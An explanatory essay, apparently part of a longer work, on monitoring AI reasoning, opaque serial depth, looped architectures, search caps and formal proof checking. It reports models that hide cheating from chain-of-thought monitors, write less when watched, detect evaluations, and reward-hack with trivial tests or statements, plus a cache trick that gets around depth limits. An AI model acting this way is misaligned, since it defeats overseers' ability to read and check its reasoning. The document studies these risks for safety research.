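*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that the benefit of additional reasoning levelled off on questions that mainly require knowledge. This is plausible, because a model that never learned a date can't derive it by writing more. The paper also cites work in which accuracy rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer, because errors accumulate. This rise and fall resembles the curve for optimisation pressure but has a different cause.

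Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked what kind of mistakes models make when they reason for a long time. They gave models the same task repeatedly and split the error into two parts:

average squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error of the average answer, and variance is the scatter around that average. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 has a squared error of 16, all of it bias. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half also has an average squared error of 16, but its average answer is right, so the error is all variance. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

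In every task and leading model measured, failures were more incoherent when the models had spent longer reasoning and acting. Larger models were more incoherent in some experiments and less so in others. Incoherent failures are harder to anticipate. After a few trials, an observer can predict and correct for a model that always gives the same wrong answer, but can't tell which way an incoherent model will err next.

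A cap on reasoning does not necessarily make failures predictable. When a problem is hard for a model, the model may both reason longer and fail more erratically, so stopping it early could leave it with an equally erratic guess. Incoherence is also only the share of a model's error that is inconsistent, so a model can become more incoherent while making fewer mistakes overall if its consistent mistakes disappear first.

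### What a checker loses when reasoning is shorter

A chain of thought is also evidence of what an agent plans to do. If a coding agent writes that it will delete a failing test, a monitor, which may be a person or another language model, can stop it before it acts. If a cap on reasoning length keeps the agent from writing this, it may still delete the test, and the monitor will have only the action to judge.

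*Monitoring Monitorability* (OpenAI, 2025) measured how monitorable models are, meaning how well a monitor can predict important facts about a model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated, from what the monitor can observe. The monitors, which were also language models, did better with the chain of thought than with actions alone, and longer chains generally made models easier to monitor. The researchers also compared a larger model at low reasoning effort with an equally capable smaller model at high reasoning effort. The smaller model was more monitorable but took more computation in total to run.

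The comparison suggests that designers who want people to be able to check a system should consider limiting the size of the network before limiting how much it writes. A small model has to write out more of its reasoning, while a large model under a tight word limit can do more of it within each forward pass, where a reader can't follow it.

These results concern verification by machines and may not carry over to people. A person with five minutes might prefer two pages of reasoning to the hundred that a language model can read in moments. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also warns that advanced agents may hide bad intentions in excessively long chains or plans. But a summary written for the reader saves time and leaves the full record intact for a monitor to search.

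A length penalty during training can make a model's reasoning easier to read by removing repetition and padding, but it also risks leading the model to compress necessary steps into private shorthand. Which of these happens seems to depend on whether the penalty conflicts with the task. Researchers trained a model to keep track of a series of coin flips under a length penalty that left too little room to spell out the steps. The model started abbreviating, and a reader could no longer tell for certain what it was tracking. A rule that the model must write in capital letters does not have this effect, because every step can still appear in the text.

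The same reasoning applies to penalties on content. Suppose a coding model earns reward for passing tests and loses reward whenever a monitor catches it writing about cheating. If cheating is the easiest way to pass, the model earns the most reward by cheating without mentioning it. Models trained this way have kept cheating but stopped writing about it. It is harder to train models on rewards that conflict like this, which may be why some experiments with penalties found no loss of readability.

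Shortening a model's reasoning may therefore lead to fewer distracted answers on some tasks and a cleaner-looking transcript. A separate test is needed to show whether the transcript is still useful for checking, such as planting misbehaviour and counting how often a reader catches it at each reasoning length.

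## Limiting what a language model can work out unseen

Capping written reasoning can leave a monitor with less to read. The opposite approach lets a model write any amount but limits what it can work out between one written token and the next. Long reasoning then has to go through text, which could help people anticipate an agent's actions and verify its answers. The research barely covers learning, and most of the readers in its tests are programs.

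### Why long reasoning has to be written down

Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. For each token, information enters at the bottom layer and moves up. Each layer can also use what lower layers computed for earlier tokens, but nothing moves back down. The top layer's result is used to output a token, which enters at the bottom in the next pass. In an ordinary transformer, therefore, the bottom layers can do further computation on a result from the top layers only if it is written as a token.

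Suppose a model has 40 layers, and each layer can carry out one instruction, such as "double the number" or "subtract 3 if it is over 50". The model can follow 40 instructions in one pass. To follow 200, it needs five passes, so it has to write down at least four intermediate results.

Each layer can also do many calculations side by side. Adding 1,024 numbers takes only ten rounds if the network adds them in pairs, then adds the 512 results in pairs, and so on. Chains in which every step needs the previous result are harder to shorten, and complexity theorists widely believe that some problems allow no such shortcut. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) gives the example of planning in a Markov decision process, the model of step-by-step choices behind the theorems on planning horizons. It should therefore be hard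 to do much planning in a single forward pass. But the theory describes how the difficulty grows with the size of the problem, and it doesn't rule out a few moves of look-ahead like those in Leela's network.

### Counting the longest unread stretch

Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, turn this argument into a number. They treat everything the model does as a circuit, a diagram of simple operations in which each operation passes its result to later ones. An operation can combine at most two numbers, for instance by adding or multiplying them, or transform a single number. They then mark the points where people can read what passes through, such as the written tokens, and define

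opaque serial depth = the longest path between readable points, in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same thing

The size restriction rules out gigantic lookup tables like Thompson's, which take so few steps to consult that every model would count as shallow.

The researchers work through a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

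1. In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight and replaces a negative result with zero. That takes 2 steps.
2. In the second hidden layer, each unit multiplies the four results by weights (1 step), adds them in pairs (2 steps) and replaces a negative total with zero (1 step). That takes 4 steps.
3. The output unit multiplies four results by weights (1 step) and adds them in pairs (2 steps). That takes 3 steps.

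The depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. The four units in a layer work at the same time, so they count once. With eight units in each hidden layer instead of four, each sum would need one more round and the depth would be 11. Adding a third hidden layer of four units to the original network would raise the depth from 9 to 13. Widening a network therefore adds little depth compared with adding layers.

Finding the shallowest circuit for a real model is impractical, but any circuit that performs the same computation gives an upper bound on the minimum depth, and one can be derived from the network's design. For Google's open Gemma 3 models at their maximum text length, the researchers calculated a bound of 4,490 for the version with 1 billion parameters and 11,662 for the version with 27 billion. The larger model has 27 times as many parameters, but its bound is only 2.6 times as high. Text length has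 little effect on the bound, and doubling it adds only 8 steps for the smaller model.

These steps are single arithmetic operations, so 4,490 of them don't correspond to 4,490 thoughts or to any number of moves ahead. The bound also doesn't show how much of the available depth a model uses. A higher bound may not even mean that a model has more depth available, because some bounds are looser than others. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated a low bound for a model that activates only some of its parameters for each token, and suggested that such designs reduce depth. In later calculations for Gemma 4, however, a model that activates about 4 billion of its 26 billion parameters had a higher bound (21,235) than a 31-billion-parameter model (13,750).

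### Designs that loosen the limit

Engineers can build language models in which results return to the lower layers without first being written as text. A looped transformer runs some or all of its layers several times before it writes a token. In latent reasoning, the model feeds its top-layer activations back into the bottom layer and writes nothing until it answers. A model could also store activations in a memory and read them again in a later conversation.

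Suppose one forward pass has a depth of 5,000 and a task takes 1,000 steps of reasoning. If nobody can read the activations, the designs compare as follows.

| Design | What happens between readable points | Longest unread stretch |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | One forward pass | 5,000 |
| Looped transformer, with all layers run four times per token | Four passes | 20,000 |
| Latent reasoning | All 1,000 passes | 5 million |
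| Lasting memory of activations | Every pass that has contributed to the memory | No fixed limit |

Some recurrent models instead carry a running summary from each token to the next, so the unread path can grow with the length of the text. But for some of these designs, all the summaries can be computed in parallel. Because the definition counts the shallowest circuit that gives the same result, their depth is only moderately higher than a transformer's, even if in practice the computer processes the tokens one at a time.

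### A model that is 28.6 or 1.1 times as deep

The definition leaves the user to decide which points are readable. This decision matters a lot for Google's DiffusionGemma, a version of a Gemma 4 model. It starts with a block of 256 random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times, rather than writing one token after another. Between revisions, it passes on the current tokens and, for each position, a blend of candidate tokens weighted by their probabilities. For example, a position might hold the word "cat" along with a blend of 60% "cat", 30% "dog" and traces of many other words.

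If people can't read the blends, all 48 revisions form one unread stretch. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, calculated a bound of 608,016 in that case, 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model. If people can read them, the longest stretch is a single revision, and the bound is 23,571, or 1.1 times that of Gemma 4. (The model usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions, which would cut the larger figure to about a third.)

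To find out which figure is fairer, the researchers kept only the eight most probable tokens in the blend at each position or, in another version, only those with a probability above 3%. The model did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science. They then examined the remaining tokens for 800 prompts from real users. With the 3% rule, most were early guesses at the final word in that position or a nearby one. The top-eight rule also kept many meaningless tokens, because once the model was nearly certain of a word, the other seven tokens were arbitrary. In separate tests, monitors could tell about as much from DiffusionGemma's output as from Gemma 4's.

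This is good evidence for the lower figure in this model. The model can do without the discarded information on these tests, but it may still use it elsewhere. Engels and colleagues warn that the result depends on how Google designed and trained DiffusionGemma, and that heavy reinforcement learning could make a future model's blends much harder to read. Even when a person can understand every intermediate version, they may not be able to tell how the model got from one to the next, because later words in the block can influence earlier ones.

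### A stricter test of readability

Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety organisation, wanted a rule that leaves less to judgement. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* accepts a step as readable only if it meets three conditions:

- The model first learned to produce human-understandable material at that step, such as text, code or images.
- The step can output only tokens whose meaning comes from that early training. If developers add 500 new symbols and train the model to reason with them, or let it pass on blends of words, the step fails.
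- Developers haven't changed the model so that its tokens stand for another kind of data. A system that translates its activations into English paragraphs and back again fails, even if the paragraphs look sensible.

Under these rules, DiffusionGemma's blends count as unreadable, so it is a deep model. Redwood Research acknowledges that interpretability research can often decode the blends, but it doubts that such methods can replace written reasoning and expects them to work less well on larger models.

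The test is stricter about architecture than about training. A chain of thought still counts as readable if training has turned it into gibberish, or if a severe length penalty has reduced it to private shorthand, like that of the model that had to track coin flips. It also counts if the model has learned in training to do several steps of reasoning in one pass. Redwood Research accepts this because the measure then depends only on the design and the training plan, so a company can calculate it before paying for training. It considered requiring legible English but decided against it, partly because companies might then train models to produce tidy text that didn't reflect the models' reasoning.

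The measure's inventors admit that it has flaws. It gives the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro a high depth largely because of a long but trivial routine that repeatedly rescales 16 numbers and couldn't hide a plan. It also barely distinguishes deeply recurrent models that send each other text from ones that send each other activations, though activations would be much harder to monitor.

Redwood Research counts operations differently from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, so its bound for the smallest Gemma 3 model is 1,954, compared with their 4,490. Depth figures are therefore mainly useful for comparison with others calculated by the same rules. Among open models that reason in text, Redwood Research found none with a depth above 17,000. Depth in these models has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters. If training computation keeps growing fivefold each year, the organisation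 expects depth to grow about 1.22-fold a year, doubling every three to four years, although running every layer twice would double it immediately.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

In early September 2026, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the news site The Information reported that part of the model was a looped transformer. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*, describes the reaction. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Several others worried less about Astra's own reasoning than that competitors might copy the technique and take it further. OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible.

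OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, then said that the computation depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", as quoted in the forum post *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* If he is right, Astra takes far fewer unread steps than the millions that latent reasoning would allow. The post also reports an argument that 32 layers run twice are no harder to monitor than 64 layers run once, because the depth is the same.

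Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that the statement would still be true if Astra had an adjustable number of loops, which OpenAI had set low and could easily raise. Developers can't adjust an ordinary transformer this way, because they fix its number of layers before training. The statement also compares Astra with a model from 2023. Redwood Research thinks OpenAI's best models just before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as they were.

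The statement also doesn't specify whether the depth is per token or for a whole text. To save work, a transformer keeps some of its activations for earlier tokens in a cache. The forum post *Recurrent kv cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* describes how a looped model could use this cache to get around a limit on loops. Suppose the model runs ten loops for each token, but the cache has room for only five. The activations from the sixth loop then overwrite those from the first, and the model's first loop on the next token builds on results that are already several loops deep. Each new token can lengthen the chain, so the unread depth grows with the length of the text, even if the text is filler. A published research model has used a cache of this kind. There is no public evidence that Astra does, and a reader of the post replied that it would be hard to reconcile with what OpenAI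 has said.

### What models solve without writing

Depth is only a proxy for how much a model can work out without writing anything down. Researchers can measure this directly by asking the model for an answer with no written steps. After Astra's release, Greenblatt wrote that it seemed able to solve hard competition mathematics problems "entirely in its head", according to Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026).

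The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since measured the change using mathematics problems, rated by the estimated time a strong competition student would need to solve them. Without written working, Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, while no model AISI had tested before got beyond about 6 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

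*Recurrent kv cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* includes a cruder test that is closer to pure serial calculation. The prompt gives four variables starting values, changes them line by line with instructions such as b = b − d, and asks for the final value of one of them. The score is the number of lines at which a model is right half the time. Astra's score was about four times that of the next-best OpenAI model and seven times GPT-4's. Astra could sometimes use statistical shortcuts to guess the result without doing every step, and its lead fell to about three times when the operations were chosen to prevent the most obvious shortcuts. This is one person's experiment, but its result is in the same direction as AISI's.

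These results don't necessarily contradict Pachocki's statement, because a modest increase in depth may have a large effect. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites earlier research by its author and colleagues, in which models with 1.3 times as many layers could do tasks twice as long without written reasoning. On that estimate, doubling the number of layers would make the tasks about six times as long, close to the jump from 6 to 40 minutes. The author has little confidence in the exact figure and expects extra loops to help less than extra layers, because every loop uses the same weights. Better training could also let a model do more with the same depth.

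Researchers disagree about how low a bound has to be. Fabien Roger proposes that a model still relies mainly on text as long as no unread path is longer than 100,000 operations. By his count, GPT-3 used about 400 in a forward pass, so a model of that depth could loop about 250 times under this rule. Geoffrey Irving, who has asked experts in circuit complexity about the question, objects that a bound guarantees little unless it is very low. The measurements favour Irving's view. Astra's reported depth is far below Roger's threshold, if he and OpenAI count in similar ways, yet the model can already solve problems without writing anything down that take a good student more than half an hour.

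### Whether the written part is true

A bound on depth limits how much reasoning can stay unwritten, but it doesn't make the written part truthful. Suppose an AI purchasing agent favours a supplier because doing so earns it a higher score. Working that out takes only a step or two, which fit easily into one forward pass. The agent can then write three pages about delivery times and product quality, which takes no more depth than giving the real reason. The bound does help with misbehaviour that needs a long chain of planning, because at least some of that chain has to go through the text.

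AISI's other findings are about how well models can control what they write. Recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still found it hard to keep up over tens of thousands of words. The report gives no figure for how often models do this in ordinary use. In 96% of runs in tests before its release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI found its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. No limit on depth would prevent that if the tasks were easy enough to do with less writing.

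Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) summarise AISI's tests in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* and conclude that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. Architecture may be only part of the cause. Pachocki also expects monitoring to become harder, for reasons he says don't depend on changes in architecture.

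### Recommendations on architecture

In January, months before the dispute, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI helped to found, published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026). It recommends that, all else being equal, developers prefer architectures that need a written chain of thought for serial reasoning, until interpretability methods give similar insight into activations. The forum also advises against training the chain of thought to look nice, which addresses truthfulness more directly than a limit on depth does. It acknowledges that reading the chain of thought won't catch harms that need no complex reasoning.

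The recommendation is only a preference, and the forum sets no maximum depth and allows other considerations to outweigh it. A developer could adopt a few loops for a large gain in efficiency and still claim to follow the recommendation, and outsiders would have no way to judge whether the gain justified the loops.

In its *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), published a week after Astra's release, Redwood Research asks companies to report the range of opaque serial depths across their models, preferably as multiples of an open model's depth, and to have an outside evaluator check the reports. Interviews with employees and a channel for whistleblowers might be enough for this, without the evaluator seeing the designs. The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including prototypes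 used only internally, since a design is easier to abandon at that stage than after release. Redwood Research also suggests that companies report how well their models perform without written reasoning, and whether a new design raises that ability out of proportion to the model's overall ability.

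## What the limits cost in performance, and when checking the answer is enough

Whether developers follow the Frontier Model Forum's recommendation, or accept any other limit on computation, will depend on how much less capable it makes their systems. Researchers can measure this loss most exactly in board games, where they can run the same program with and without search and compare how well the two versions play.

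### The price of switching off search

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports a tournament between several versions of DeepMind's Go program, with five seconds for each move. AlphaGo Zero, which had learned only by playing against itself, reached an Elo rating of 5,185. Its network without search, which played the move with the highest probability, reached 3,055.

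The Elo formula turns a rating gap into an expected result. For the weaker player, it is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. The gap here is 5,185 − 3,055 = 2,130 points, and 2,130/400 is 5.325. Ten to that power is about 211,000, so the network without search should win about one game in 211,000 against the full program. The same calculation gives its prospects against the older versions.

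| Opponent | Rating | What the network should win without search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 | 37 games in 100 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 | 2 games in 100 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | 4,858 | 1 game in 32,000 |
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 | 1 game in 211,000 |

The last two figures are extrapolations, since nobody plays enough games to observe such rare wins. The formula is reliable over smaller gaps. It predicts that AlphaGo Zero would win 87 games in 100 against AlphaGo Master, and AlphaGo Zero won 89 in a match with longer thinking times.

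Switching off search took AlphaGo Zero from far above the best human players to roughly the level of the program that beat a European champion. The loss was smaller in chess, where Leela's network alone is about 570 Elo points weaker than the full program and should score about 4 points in 100 games against it.

These losses come from capping only the finished program. During training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 rollouts before every move, and its network learned from the results. A cap that also applied to training would probably have lowered its rating by much more than 2,130 points.

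Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on games by human experts. It predicted professional players' moves better than the self-taught AlphaGo Zero did, so people could probably have anticipated its moves more easily. But AlphaGo Zero was beating it within the first 24 hours of training.

### Buying the strength back with training

A developer whose system has a cap on search can use more computation in training instead. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much extra training makes up for less search in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, each trying to connect two opposite sides. Jones trained about 200 networks by AlphaZero's method on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, saved copies at many stages of training, and had the copies play each other.

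On the largest board, a program given ten times as much training computation could play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the search, down to a minimum of one position. Jones's standard search examined 64 positions. To match it, a program limited to four positions would need about ten times the training, and a program limited to one would need about 34 times.

Without the extra training, the same cap would make the program much weaker. Ten times the training computation added about 500 Elo points, so cutting the search to a fifteenth should remove about 500. The capped program would then score about 5 points in 100 games against the uncapped one. This applies only while more computation still improves play. Once a network plays perfectly, as Jones's best ones nearly did on these small boards, capping its search doesn't weaken it.

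But each extra row and column multiplied the training computation needed for perfect play by seven. If that continued, a 13 × 13 board would take 7⁴ = 2,401 times as much as a 9 × 9 board. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites similar growth in strength with training computation in Connect Four and Pentago. It is an open question whether training can replace search at the same rate in those games, or in anything that isn't a game.

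Replacing search with training suits some developers. They pay for training once but for search every time someone uses the program, so a heavily used program may be cheaper to run if most of its skill is in its weights. A cap on search pushes developers further towards networks that produce no lines of play for people to examine.

### When depth stops mattering

How much a cap reduces performance may also depend on how far training has progressed. *Comparing Machine and Human Learning in a Planning Task of Intermediate Complexity* followed AlphaZero agents as they learned a board game harder than most laboratory tasks but simpler than chess. The agents planned further ahead as they improved, much as people do with practice, and the deeper planning made them stronger. But the quality of the policy network's proposals contributed most to their strength, and planning depth contributed less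 late in training than earlier.

The better policy produced much of the extra depth. Suppose a program can examine about 1,000 continuations. If its network rates ten moves as plausible at every turn, the search reaches three ply (10³ = 1,000). If training narrows this to two moves, the same search reaches ten ply (2¹⁰ = 1,024). A cap on rollouts therefore lets a program plan further ahead as its network improves, so people could not rely on the cap to keep its plans short. A cap on depth does not have this problem, and this evidence suggests that it also reduces a well-trained agent's performance less than a half-trained one's.

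But winning games may be too easy a test of how much shallow planning hurts performance. *Limitations in Planning Ability in AlphaZero* found that agents that played four-in-a-row strongly still failed 93% of a set of puzzles. A program can win most of its games without facing the positions it would misplay. Adding a position-scoring method modelled on human players raised the agents' accuracy on the puzzles by 15%.

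### The price of shorter reasoning

The nearest equivalent to a cap on search in a language model is a lower reasoning effort, which makes the model write less before it answers. To measure the effect of such a cap, a researcher would run one model at low and high effort on the same questions and compare scores and costs. Comparing different models is less informative, because a newer model may also have had better training.

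*AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), a post on the blog gu-log about data from the research group Epoch AI, reports that GPT-5.2 at low effort matched an earlier model's score of 27% on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, using 5 million tokens instead of 43 million. A cap of 5 million tokens would have severely handicapped the earlier model. This comparison is less informative than one between GPT-5.2 at low and high effort, which would show how much performance the cap sacrifices.

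A moderate cap should reduce performance only a little on questions that mainly test knowledge, and most on tasks that need long chains of dependent steps, which a transformer has to write down. Such chains are common in research mathematics.

A rough calculation suggests that a human-scale cap would allow far less computation than AI now uses in research mathematics. On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI announced hundreds of manuscripts by an internal model on open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, estimate that the average result took very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens, or $100 to $1,000. A token is about three-quarters of an English word, so reading that much at 250 words a minute would take between 50 and 1,000 hours. A cap set at what one person can read in an eight-hour day would allow the model about 160,000 tokens,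 between a sixth and a 125th of that estimate. The model would presumably have solved fewer problems under such a cap, though the token counts don't show how many fewer.

### Why a fixed cap keeps loosening

A cap on computation will reduce performance less next year than it does this year, because developers keep finding ways to get the same results from less computation. The Go programs in Silver and colleagues' tournament show this. In 2015, AlphaGo Fan used search and ran on 176 graphics processors. Two years later, AlphaGo Zero's network was only 89 points weaker without any search. With search, AlphaGo Zero ran on 4 of Google's specialised chips and was 1,446 points stronger than AlphaGo Lee, which had used 48 (possibly of a different type). A regulator who had banned search in Go programs in 2015, to keep them below the level of a European champion, would have had to reconsider the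 ban by 2017.

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated how fast the lowest cost of reaching a given score with a language model has fallen, using five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. On average, the cost fell 47% every quarter, or about 13-fold a year. On GPQA Diamond, a doctorate-level multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology, a score of 75% cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

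If a regulator limits a model to one cent a question, then at the average rate of price decline, that cent buys a score that would have cost 13 cents a year earlier and $1.69 two years earlier. To keep the model's ability constant, the regulator would have to divide the limit by 13 every year, bringing it to 1/2,197 of a cent after three years.

Even that schedule would be wrong for most tasks. Roodman and Bye found that costs fell 7- to 10-fold a year on games and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. The decline was fastest, at about 75-fold a year, when a level of performance was new, and it slowed to 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a 5- to 10-fold yearly decline, but cites other estimates of about 3-fold on a mathematics competition and up to 1,000-fold at some levels of performance.

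All of these are prices, which also fall when chips get cheaper or companies compete. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can briefly charge extra for a new ability until rivals catch up. A cap on the number of operations would therefore loosen more slowly than a cap on spending. But even a spending cap is a restriction. *The Price of Progress* reports that GPQA Diamond scores at a fixed cost improved at about half the usual rate.

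People's planning does not improve 13-fold a year. A cap on computation that keeps a model's answers easy enough for people to verify today may allow much harder answers in two years. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than its overseer can evaluate. This avoids the problem by tying the limit to the overseer, but the developer then has to keep measuring what the overseer can follow.

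### Letting the search run and checking the result

The main alternative is to leave the search unlimited and check what it finds. This works best where finding an answer is much harder than checking it, as in factoring. Suppose a 20-digit number is the product of two ten-digit primes. Finding them by trying possible divisors one after another may take billions of divisions, but checking them takes only about 100 single-digit multiplications and some addition. With a 40-digit number, the check takes about four times as long, while the range of possible divisors grows ten-billion-fold. There are far better methods of factoring, but the check is the same whether the primes came from a long search or a guess.

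A mathematical proof has the same property if someone writes it out in enough detail. If a proof has 1,000 steps and ten plausible choices at each, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ sequences to search, but a checker only has to confirm that each of the 1,000 steps follows from earlier ones. Computers can do this with a proof assistant such as Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. The author writes the theorem and its proof as code, and Lean checks each step against fixed logical rules. *From Trust to Verification* (2026), an article by the Simons Foundation, explains that Lean addresses a "trust bottleneck" that exists because no mathematician can personally verify every result that others have proved.

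In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room it takes to turn a needle around. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case the year before. The models found the proof on 18 October, and by the next day it had been written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Human referees often need months to check a long paper in this field. OpenAI published both versions on 26 October, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. People could confirm that the proof was valid without predicting or retracing the models' search. A cap on that search would have made the discovery less likely, and it would not have made the result more certain.

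OpenAI announced another result that day about the gap between finding an answer and checking it. The exponential time hypothesis concerns puzzles in which someone has to set many true-or-false switches to satisfy a long list of conditions, each involving at most three switches. Checking a proposed setting takes one pass through the list. The hypothesis is that the time needed to find a setting grows exponentially with the number of switches in the worst case. OpenAI's models proved this false, so finding solutions is easier than most experts had assumed. It may still be far harder than checking them, but for many problems the size of the gap has only been conjectured, and people who rely on it should expect some of those conjectures to be wrong.

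### What a person still has to read

Lean confirms that a proof establishes the theorem as someone wrote it in code, but it doesn't check whether that is the theorem people care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, illustrates this with two lines of code that appear to state Fermat's Last Theorem. The code states that for whole numbers a, b and c and any n of 3 or more, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. In Lean, these whole numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, though it would reject any attempted proof.

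A mistake in the other direction would be harder to notice. If the code required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number would qualify, so the theorem would be trivially true and Lean would accept a very short proof. Rewarding an AI system for every proof Lean accepts would encourage it to write such statements, much as the model in the programming experiment wrote ten copies of a trivial test. So a person should write the statement, or at least read it.

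Reading the statement is sometimes easy. An expert needs less than a minute for the two lines about Fermat. But many advanced concepts are not yet in Lean's standard library, and a statement that uses them has to include their definitions. A draft statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions. The company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what that theorem means, and the Xena post reports that its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works, since a mistake in the list would probably have made the theorem false and impossible to prove. This evidence is reasonable,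 but much weaker than the certainty people associate with a computer-checked proof.

OpenAI's manuscripts of 6 October show how much Lean code can leave out in practice. About 45% of the 722 papers came with Lean code, which covered 290 theorems. For about 38 of these, the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved more, but a reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily have assumed that it did.

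Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Xena reported that by mid-November many of the papers still lacked this check and similar ones, but saw no reason to expect failures. Lean's value is clearer from the other papers, three of which OpenAI withdrew because of a sign error. None of the three had Lean code.

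One person's computer may also not be powerful enough to run the check. Anthropic produced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean code and asked the Xena blogger to examine it. His computer ran out of memory, but the code compiled on a machine Anthropic lent him, which had 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Lean also had a bug this year of the kind that can let a checker accept an invalid proof. Such a bug is a much smaller risk than an unread statement, because many people examine Lean, while perhaps nobody examines a particular set of definitions.

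With a formal proof, people check the statement instead of the whole argument. The statement is usually far shorter, and its length doesn't depend on how much search went into the proof. It would therefore make more sense to limit the statement to human scale than to limit the search. For example, a developer could require statements and definitions that an expert can read in a day.

### Tasks without a specification

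Computers can't check most work, because nobody can write code that defines what makes a market analysis sound or a medical explanation clear. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work. *Our latest work* reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, although those two models lead its index of benchmark results. Questions with set answers had not revealed the models' shortcomings, and people had to judge the work itself.

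Sometimes people can specify only part of what a task requires. In a steel mill like the one at Hoogovens, a simple program could block any command that would drive a roller above a safe speed, however the controller arrived at it, but could not confirm that the steel will be good. A limit on total payments to one supplier would stop the accounts program that empties the account in fifty ordinary-looking payments, but only if someone thought of that danger beforehand. A quantilizer's guarantee also covers harms that nobody has listed, which is a reason to keep limits on selection where specifications are incomplete.

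People also need enough time to check the answer. Readers can take a month to check a proof, but the operators of a rolling mill have only seconds. The case for human-scale limits is strongest when no specification exists and the decision can't wait, because people then depend on being able to follow or anticipate the system's steps. When there is more time, developers can train a model to write solutions that a weaker checker can follow, though this makes the model somewhat less accurate.

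Human checking probably doesn't get cheaper nearly as fast as AI computation. A reader who commented on Roodman and Bye's article argued that finished work also requires retries, tests and a person who approves it, so its cost should fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year. If so, checking will make up a growing share of the price of AI work, and a company may accept somewhat less capability in exchange for answers that take less time to check.

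### Correct results that teach nobody

Checking a proof by computer does not by itself help people learn from it. A mathematician can accept the local smoothing conjecture as true because Lean has checked the proof, and still not know why it holds. OpenAI describes its October manuscripts as "raw research data" and has asked outside experts to organise groups to work on understanding the new results. Little material is available for studying how the model found its earlier proofs. Leech and colleagues found prompts and summaries of its attempts for only ten of them.

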